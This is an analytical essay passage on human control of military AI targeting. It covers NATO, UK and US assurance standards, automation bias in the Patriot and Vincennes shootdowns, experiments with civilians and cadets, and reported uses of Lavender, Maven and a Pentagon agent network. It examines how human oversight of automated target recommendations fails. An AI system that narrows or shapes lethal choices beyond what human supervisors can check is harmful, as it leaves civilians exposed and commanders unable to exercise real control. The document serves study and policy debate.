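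The group then drafted sample requirements for each dimension. One is that a system "SHALL" provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed text with a measurable criterion and a suitable test. The draft specifies what to measure but not how much time is sufficient, so a project could fill the brackets with "two seconds".

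The group's final report appeared in December 2025. It contains 17 possible approaches to ensuring control, from technical design to training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The report is non-binding research advice, so outsiders have no compliance to check. Some measuring tools are also missing, and a NATO STO summary of a symposium on human control in information warfare called for "robust evaluation metrics".

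NATO's Data and AI Review Board is the body that could turn such advice into an alliance standard. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, universities, industry or civil society. When the board began work on a certification standard in February 2023, NATO said the standard would translate its principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, and would be ready by the end of that year. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a slide presentation from May 2024 by a NATO adviser, Nguyen (2024), still listed translating the principles into standards among the board's aims and mentioned no finished certificate. By late 2026 there was no known public record that the board had issued one.

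Even a finished standard might not set limits on weapons. NATO describes it as a process standard, which would normally certify that a team followed certain steps, not that its product performed to a certain level. A team could then pass by carefully documenting its reasons for a poor choice. NATO bodies must comply with the standard "once issued", but member states, which own most of the weapons, may choose whether to adopt it. The leaders of NATO's own AI projects assess themselves periodically, and NATO's published description does not provide for outside inspectors or for publication of the self-assessments. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

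Britain's JSP 936 has more force, since it uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. For every agreed context of use, Ministry of Defence staff must state where people are involved and who is responsible, and re-examine both if the context changes. They must constrain the system's behaviour, for instance by area, time or function. They must also set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the appropriate authority has reviewed it.

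JSP 936 could therefore support most of the eight requirements for the munition. It does not provide the numbers, but it suggests that they could come from the method the AI replaces. The staff must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable, and the new system may then have to do at least as well overall. Setting numbers for the munition this way would require data on how often artillery crews and pilots now mistake lorries for launchers.

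The ministry acknowledges that explaining an individual decision by a machine-learning system can be impossible, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. This standard is easier to meet than a rule requiring users to be able to explain a weapon's behaviour, but it makes the quality of the tests more important.

A project that cannot meet some of the requirements may "tailor" the directive after assessing and managing the added risk. The cover note calls the directive an "ideal end state" in many respects, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. This is a sensible way to introduce new rules, but it makes it hard to tell whether a system complies at any given time.

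Checks on compliance are mainly internal. Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025) reported that all of them had done so. Their executive boards send annual statements of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent secretary. The most serious ethical risks also go to that official or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The public can read the directive, but *Supporting Resources*, part of a discussion tool made with Dstl, lists the directive's second part, the toolkit for ethical risk assessment, as unavailable to the public.

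Suppliers see more than the public does. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry's guidance for industry uses "system cards" to record a whole system's risks and environment, and sets out what evidence suppliers should provide. An inspector with access to a munition's card could compare the munition's stated limits with its test results. The public can establish only that Britain has a procedure, not whether a particular weapon passed it.

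The American equivalent is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced in *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023). It is voluntary and helps project teams find, record and reduce risks. Its central questionnaire, SHIELD, has six activities that the team completes in sequence. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* adds that users can trace each element to the Pentagon's ethical principles, including "governable", and choose from more than 70 tools, most of them open source.

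Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, presented a shorter version of the toolkit for rapid deployment, with only the most essential questions. He also listed links to other standards, including MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. Those standards could matter more than the questionnaire, because a contract can require a supplier to follow a safety standard. The toolkit sets no minimum for human involvement, so a team can answer every question and still give its operator only two seconds to decide. Outsiders have no general right to see the answers. It is unclear whether the Pentagon still expected teams to use the toolkit in 2026.

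### Open wording or minimum thresholds

Supporters of open wording can point out that numerical limits quickly become outdated. If engineers reduced the munition's error rate from 2% to 0.2%, it could search the same road for two and a half hours with the same expected 0.25 wrong engagements. A treaty that fixed the limit at 15 minutes would then restrict a useful weapon without protecting more people. The enemy would also know that it could evade the weapon by hiding its launchers for just over 15 minutes.

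Open wording also lets allies with different policies sign the same text. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a British one of "appropriate human oversight". JSP 936 itself bases British policy on "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO might not have agreed on a governability principle in 2021 if it had insisted on settling these differences first.

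Neither argument rules out a figure for each weapon in each setting, and a project can revise that figure when the software improves. Without a figure, testers can report how the munition behaved but not whether it passed.

Interoperability is another reason for common thresholds. Suppose a British battery launches the munition and an American battalion takes control of it as it crosses a boundary. If the munition is designed to abandon its attack when the link fails but the Americans expect it to continue, they may send troops into an area where the launchers it was meant to destroy are still working. The opposite mistake could leave troops under a live munition that they think has shut itself down. Even if the two armies disagree about the philosophy of human control, they need to agree on what happens when the link fails and who may call off the attack.

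Thresholds also make it easier to hold people to account. If the specification required that the operator have 30 seconds and, according to the log, she had eight, investigators can ask who accepted the change. If it required only an appropriate interval, investigators must decide afterwards how long she should have had, and the people who approved the system can argue that eight seconds was reasonable. A threshold can also protect a commander who can show that she stayed within the tested limits.

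If a threshold requires designers to give operators at least 30 seconds, every designer may allow only 30 seconds, even where an operator needs two minutes. If the department that wants the weapon also sets the thresholds, it can choose figures that the weapon already meets. Tests also cost money that a programme may prefer to spend on more drones. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that "Responsible AI is not free", and list training, skills and technical assurance among the costs.

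The case for thresholds is nevertheless stronger, provided that they apply to particular systems and uses. NATO could keep "appropriate" in its principle and require every project to specify all eight variables before fielding, test them with real operators, and repeat the relevant tests after a significant update. A common minimum could require that somebody on duty has the authority to stop the weapon, and that the weapon's behaviour after losing the link is known and tested, without having to set a universal number of seconds or square kilometres. The exact figures may have to stay secret, but inspectors with the right clearances from another member state could check them against the test records.

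## Whether human supervisors exercise judgment in practice

Even when a specification gives an operator 30 seconds, clear information and the authority to refuse, she may still approve whatever the software proposes. The case for human control assumes that she uses her own judgment. Evidence on whether operators do so comes from investigations of a few well-documented disasters and from experiments with volunteers.

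### How supervision fails

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, such as when an operator approves a strike on a harvester that the software has labelled a launcher. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as when an operator overlooks a bus that the software did not mark.

People can also trust a machine too little. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. After ten false alarms, a ship's crew may ignore an eleventh alarm triggered by a real missile. Teaching operators to be suspicious of the machine could therefore prevent them from shooting down an airliner, but it could also lead them to ignore a missile that sinks their ship.

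More accurate software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of experiments in which people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The total harm may still fall, because better software makes fewer mistakes. But operators who caught errors in a less accurate system may still miss them in a more accurate one.

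Supervision also involves long periods in which nothing happens. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, much of it as an engineering psychologist. He quotes a general who described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at staying alert through such a shift. They also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on around them, so they are slow to notice something abnormal and take control. Over a longer period, they lose the skills they need to take control.

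Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems, and in his experience officials could accept little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting this requirement.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. The Army became much more confident in that mode after using it against Iraqi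 Scud missiles in 1991.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the jet began its descent, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Cove gives an interval of three minutes, but counts from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft.

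The Tornado did not reply because its identification equipment had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

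The crew therefore had very little to base a judgment on. Asking the aircraft to identify itself was not an independent check, because the software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached might have died. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", followed the rules and not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

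The Tornado case supports the campaigners' view that human approval alone is not meaningful control. The Patriot crew took a positive action to start the attack, as the NGO Article 36 requires, but lacked the adequate information it also requires. The case also supports setting control by context. The British inquiry found the classification criteria much too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might have prevented the alarm.

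After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. Then, in April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. On Hawley's account, there was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

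The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a simpler explanation from Central Command, which found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. Under either explanation, several people were supervising the system and none prevented the error.

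If Hawley is right, adding another human step is not enough. The commanders had added one, but the officer who took it did not realise he was deciding to fire. An Army board later recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong more than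 half the time.

A journalist quoted in an AI Incident Database report said the system identified spurious targets as incoming ballistic missiles, which left operators wondering whether the missiles were real.

The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

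Hawley was less optimistic about what operators could do. The Army Research Laboratory began its own study in 2004 because the general in charge of air defence worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. In Hawley's summary, the Army had trusted the system naively and failed to prepare crews to oversee it. After 1991 it had reduced their training and put less experienced people at the consoles. He also thinks it may in many respects be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, giving operators more control will help only when they are highly expert.

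Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has an interest in being proved right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system. These findings are more than 20 years old, and newer software may classify aircraft better than Patriot's programmed criteria did. The findings about boredom and misplaced trust are less likely to be out of date, because they concern how people behave.

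The findings partly support the American position and partly weaken it. Better versions of the training, tests and interfaces that Directive 3000.09 requires might have prevented both shootdowns. But Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit the directive's exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons, and that exemption is harder to justify if people often cannot supervise such weapons.

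### The USS Vincennes

Whereas the Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made a fatal mistake even though the data on their screens were correct. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian patrol boats, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at a fighter's speed. The Navy's investigation found that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

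*Tragedy Without Blame*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, pointed out that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. People could therefore make sense of the data, at least on a ship that was not in the same position as the Vincennes.

The crew also tried to check the aircraft's identity. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's Aegis combat system detected the airliner's civilian identification signal, but an operator wrongly linked the airliner to a military signal as well, from a plane on the ground. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the link because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both signals. He still had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved a change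 of time zone.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's history supports only the weaker claim that Aegis detected the right signal and displayed the right figures, while people had to work out what the aircraft was. This does not establish that Aegis would have held fire with nobody in charge.

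The case still supports the American argument that more human involvement does not always protect civilians, especially when the person deciding is under fire.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Vincennes and Patriot incidents and the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. When an operator correctly dismisses a false track, there is no crash to investigate, so these disasters cannot establish how often supervision works.

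### An experiment with 9,000 civilians

Experiments can also count successes. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave a simple identification task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They ran the survey in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Horowitz also helped revise Directive 3000.09.

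Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. A supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their original choice.

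The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right. Some rounds had no advice.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by about 3.5 points. Participants' skill seemed to matter more. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

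People with some background in AI were more likely to switch after AI advice than those with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

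Participants who switched may have been correcting an error, since the advice was right about half the time. The fall to 16% could therefore mean that people who know AI well use it wisely, or only that they are stubborn. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But the estimate for the top of the index depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

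Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were reasonable stand-ins because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there was no reason to expect them to do this differently from the public. That is plausible for a quick visual judgment, but the volunteers had no commander, rules of engagement or incoming missile, and no long run of good advice to make them complacent. The experiment is therefore much more informative about how people weigh a single recommendation than about how a Patriot crew would do so near the end of a quiet shift.

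### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Apart from the practice scores, the figures in the table come from the easier rounds with AI advice.

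| Measure | Civilians, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which they switched to wrong advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. That would explain why the estimated chances, which adjust for other differences between the groups, are about twice as high. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

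The paper's conclusion that people reject good advice much more often than they follow bad advice is doubtful, because its figure for rejected good advice is probably too high. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of all rounds. If the advice was correct in about half the rounds, cadets would have rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure more likely includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change.

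Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often when it had been tested extensively, while the matched civilians switched at almost the same rate either way.

Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the researchers could not assign people to West Point at random. The cadets volunteered, were better at the task, and took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in that analysis, so the cadets' greater care may not have come from being taught about AI.

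The results give modest support to the American view that trained people can exercise real judgment over a machine's advice, but they do not establish that such judgment is enough. At the estimated rate, a cadet given 100 wrong recommendations would switch to the wrong answer about eight times. She would make further errors whenever she and the software had independently made the same mistake. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the AI's advice was randomly right or wrong, not produced by a working model. A current language model could also give reasons and answer questions from an officer who doubted its advice, which might make her either more careful or easier to persuade.

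### How well the remedies work

After 2003, Army instructors added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. In 2017, however, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events departed from the script. He wanted longer training with difficult cases instead of rote drills, and crews who stayed in the job long enough to become proficient. He gave no error rates from before and after the changes, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The Army could measure it by inserting false targets into exercises without warning and counting how many each crew rejects.

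Telling people how far to trust the software had a small effect on the general public and a larger one on the cadets. But the label in these experiments described the adviser's testing in general, and an operator needs to know how uncertain the software is about the object on her screen. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and check it independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

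Another remedy is to ask for the operator's judgment before revealing the machine's answer. Both experiments did this with every participant, so they cannot measure how much it helps, and the cadets and civilians made their errors despite it. The operator also needs information other than the machine's classification. The method could help an operator watching video of a possible launcher, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a radar track, a symbol and the lack of a reply to an identification signal.

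Workload limits are hard to set because both too much and too little work can cause errors. Participants switched more often in Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, but the effect of time pressure can't be separated out because those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Limiting the number of alerts might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, but it could make a Patriot shift even duller. Hawley accepts that people who insist on controlling each engagement may be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. This supports setting workload limits by context, as long as each unit tests them on its own crews.

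Moving the decision to a higher headquarters also has drawbacks. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft in that phase of the war, but they did not fire at anything else either. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to obtain permission, and the new rule went untested only because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

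## What human involvement means when software recommends the target

Patriot's software classified an aircraft already in flight, and the crew had to decide about that one aircraft. Decision-support software in a headquarters works earlier and on a larger scale. It searches satellite pictures, intercepted signals and drone video, proposes targets, and may suggest a weapon for each. An officer then approves or rejects the proposals, but the software has already determined which ones she sees.

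### Why the Geneva text leaves these systems out

The GGE's agreed description of autonomous weapons does not cover software that only lists targets, because the software does not engage them. If a person picks each target from the list, the description does not cover the weapon that strikes it either.

A weapons treaty can reasonably exclude software that only recommends targets, because a treaty that covered everything that informs an attack would have no clear limit. It would include even the software commanders use to forecast the weather and plan fuel deliveries. The people who approve targets also keep all their duties under international humanitarian law.

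The exclusion applies only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target, and approving a target may not amount to determining it. Suppose an officer approves 400 proposals in an hour without opening any of them, and munitions are fired at all 400 positions. She has arguably determined none of the targets. But the Chair's statement does not settle how much thought a determination requires, so a government could count each of her approvals as one.

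Lawmakers can write a rule that covers software that recommends targets. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, quotes a White House policy that forbids federal agencies from using AI intended to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Because the policy includes "informing", it also covers software used to prepare the decision.

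Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent for conventional targets. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would direct the Pentagon to create one for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The word "materially" would presumably exclude systems with only a minor influence, such as most weather forecasting. The new policy would have to address human involvement, testing and auditability. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the draft lists target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation among the uses it would cover.

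### How a list narrows the choice

Suppose the brigade's software examines 2,000 vehicles across a province, 40 of them rocket launchers. As in the earlier example, it recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for them. It will flag 36 launchers and about 39 other vehicles, so the list has 75 entries. The officer starts at the top and has time to examine 20 before the next update.

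She can refuse any of those 20, but she has no say over the other 55 unless she departs from the ranking. She cannot add any of the 1,925 vehicles that the software filtered out, which include four launchers, because she never sees them.

Somebody chose how the software ranks targets, probably months earlier and in a different place, and the officer may not know which method they chose. Launchers parked in the open will come top if the list starts with the matches with the highest confidence scores, but launchers hidden between houses may come top if it starts with the greatest threats to the town. In that case, she will spend her limited time on the attacks most likely to kill civilians.

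Omissions are harder for an operator to notice than a bad ranking. If an old database still lists a school as a barracks, nothing on the screen will give the operator a reason to look again. The software may also list three ways to strike a launcher tonight but leave out the option of waiting until the street is empty.

Like software, people narrow the choice of targets. Stanley (2026) recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee that intelligence analysts used to spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Tired analysts overlook things and leave no log of what they missed. A fair comparison is therefore between the software's list and the one exhausted people would have produced.

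Planning with software also weakens the checks that people provide, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. Planners, he said, now ask software what to attack and with which weapons, and then have it build the plan. The model may consider the same factors, but understanding how it reached its answer is almost impossible. If one analyst in ten confuses harvesters with launchers, the other nine may catch the error, but a model that confuses them will do so on every list until somebody corrects it.

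### What states have said about such systems

No international text specific to military AI legally requires states to give humans a particular role in decision support. Governments have instead endorsed several political texts.

The United States led the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration applies to military AI in general, so it covers software that only gives advice. The State Department described it as "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*.

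The other texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea led the process that produced the first two texts, and Spain hosted the third summit.

| Text | Wording on the human role | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Use within a "responsible human chain of command and control" | 47 states by November 2023, 58 a year later |
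| The Hague, Call to Action, 2023 | Human oversight that allows for people's limited time and capacity | More than 50 |
| Seoul, Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement", including measures on judgment and control over force | More than 60 |
| A Coruña, Pathways to Action, 2026 | Decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" | 45 |

The count of 47 comes from Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and the counts for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

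The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) addresses decision support most directly. It states that the degree of human involvement should be appropriate to the operational context, the function, the technology and human factors "such as training and fatigue". This is another open standard, but a government that took fatigue seriously would have to ask how many targets one officer can review in a shift. The text also calls for audit trails, incident reports and a structured period of familiarisation before operators use a system. It would hold states and individuals accountable for omissions as well as actions, which matters because software can do harm by leaving something off the screen. The text introduces all of these provisions with the words "we invite", so it does not require any of them.

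Fewer states accepted the A Coruña declaration than the earlier summit texts. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, and the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish government's list of endorsements, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), later grew to 45 states, still without those two or Israel. The countries behind the best-documented targeting software therefore did not endorse the text that addresses it most directly. RSIS also found that the document left out three of the five core recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission, and thought it unclear whether another summit would follow.

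The UN General Assembly has opened a separate process through two non-binding resolutions on AI in the military domain, 79/239 of 2024 and 80/58 of 2025. The first affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) described this process as more formal and inclusive than the REAIM summits, with a first informal meeting due in Geneva in June 2026.

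In a 2019 paper on AI and machine learning in armed conflict, the ICRC recommended that such systems help human decision-makers, not replace them. It said designers may need to build them to inform decisions at a pace people can follow. That conflicts with the main reason armed forces buy the software, which is to make decisions faster.

Under international humanitarian law, an officer's duty to verify a target is not reduced when a computer proposes it. Lyngaas (2026) found in a CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

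### The dispute over Lavender

The most detailed public allegations that people approved targets without exercising judgment concern an Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said that officers often checked only that the person was a man. They also said that the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

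The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both accounts could be partly true. A database that combines sources can still give each person a score, and officers can treat the result as a target list even if their orders forbid it. The accounts of how officers behaved are harder to reconcile. Logs of what they opened and for how long could resolve much of the disagreement, but the army has not published any. The 20-second and 10% figures remain allegations because the officers spoke anonymously and no outsider has been able to verify either number.

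If the allegations are right, the kind of check matters as much as its length. Confirming that a target is a man would catch a record mistakenly attached to a woman, but not a male police officer or aid worker with the same name or habits as a fighter. The second error is more likely in a system that infers membership from patterns in data. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and almost all the men among them would pass this check even if an officer spent ten minutes on it.

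### Maven and the war in Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir built its successor, the Maven Smart System, which puts many kinds of intelligence on one digital map. In a video that Lyngaas describes, Cameron Stanley showed the system identifying possible targets and moving them into a workflow for military leaders, a job that had previously taken eight or nine separate systems. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

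The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The figure is not a count of strikes that AI proposed, because "enabled" could cover anything from finding a target to displaying one that analysts had chosen years earlier. In the same statement, Stanley credited wider data use with cutting the time to synchronise targeting in the region "from weeks to hours". The two claims about speed presumably describe different stages of targeting, and neither shows how long anyone spent on a single target.

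American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many officers work at once and planners could have vetted fixed targets long before the war. The worry is that the software also reduces the number of officers. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, compares a 20-person team using Maven with some 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people spent whole 12-hour shifts vetting 1,000 new targets in a day, they would have about 14 minutes for each. It is not publicly known whether Central Command worked this way.

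Several sources told Lyngaas that Anthropic's Claude was among the tools that sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. His answer does not address how a list of flagged targets affects the person who decides.

Members of Congress have asked whether AI contributed to an American strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed, while Bloomberg estimated 120. The Pentagon announced an investigation. No public evidence establishes that software proposed the school as a target, or that an officer relied on software when approving the strike. An outdated map and a hurried human planner could produce the same result, and investigators can distinguish between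 these explanations only if someone recorded what each person and program contributed.

More automation could also prevent such errors. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the report carried by NDTV, that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. A flagged anomaly gives the officer a reason to refuse the target, which is more useful to her than a higher confidence score.

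### The agent network and the 2026 doctrine

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), says the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". It adds that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, describes a broader scope on its website, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Early uses include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

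If a commander picks from the options, the network selects nothing in the Geneva sense. But the software had narrowed the 2,000 vehicles in the example to 75 before anyone looked.

A chain of agents also makes the options harder to trace. One agent might translate an intercepted call, a second link the speaker to a building, and a third rank the building as a target, and the commander would see only the ranking. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official not directly affiliated with the program said that keeping track of every agent's performance across the department is a major challenge. The outlet reported that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Stanley counted more than 60,000 agents on the department's general-purpose AI platform in May and said some of them give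 real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. If an officer asks one agent whether a target proposed by another is lawful, the answer may be a useful second opinion, or it may repeat the first agent's mistake.

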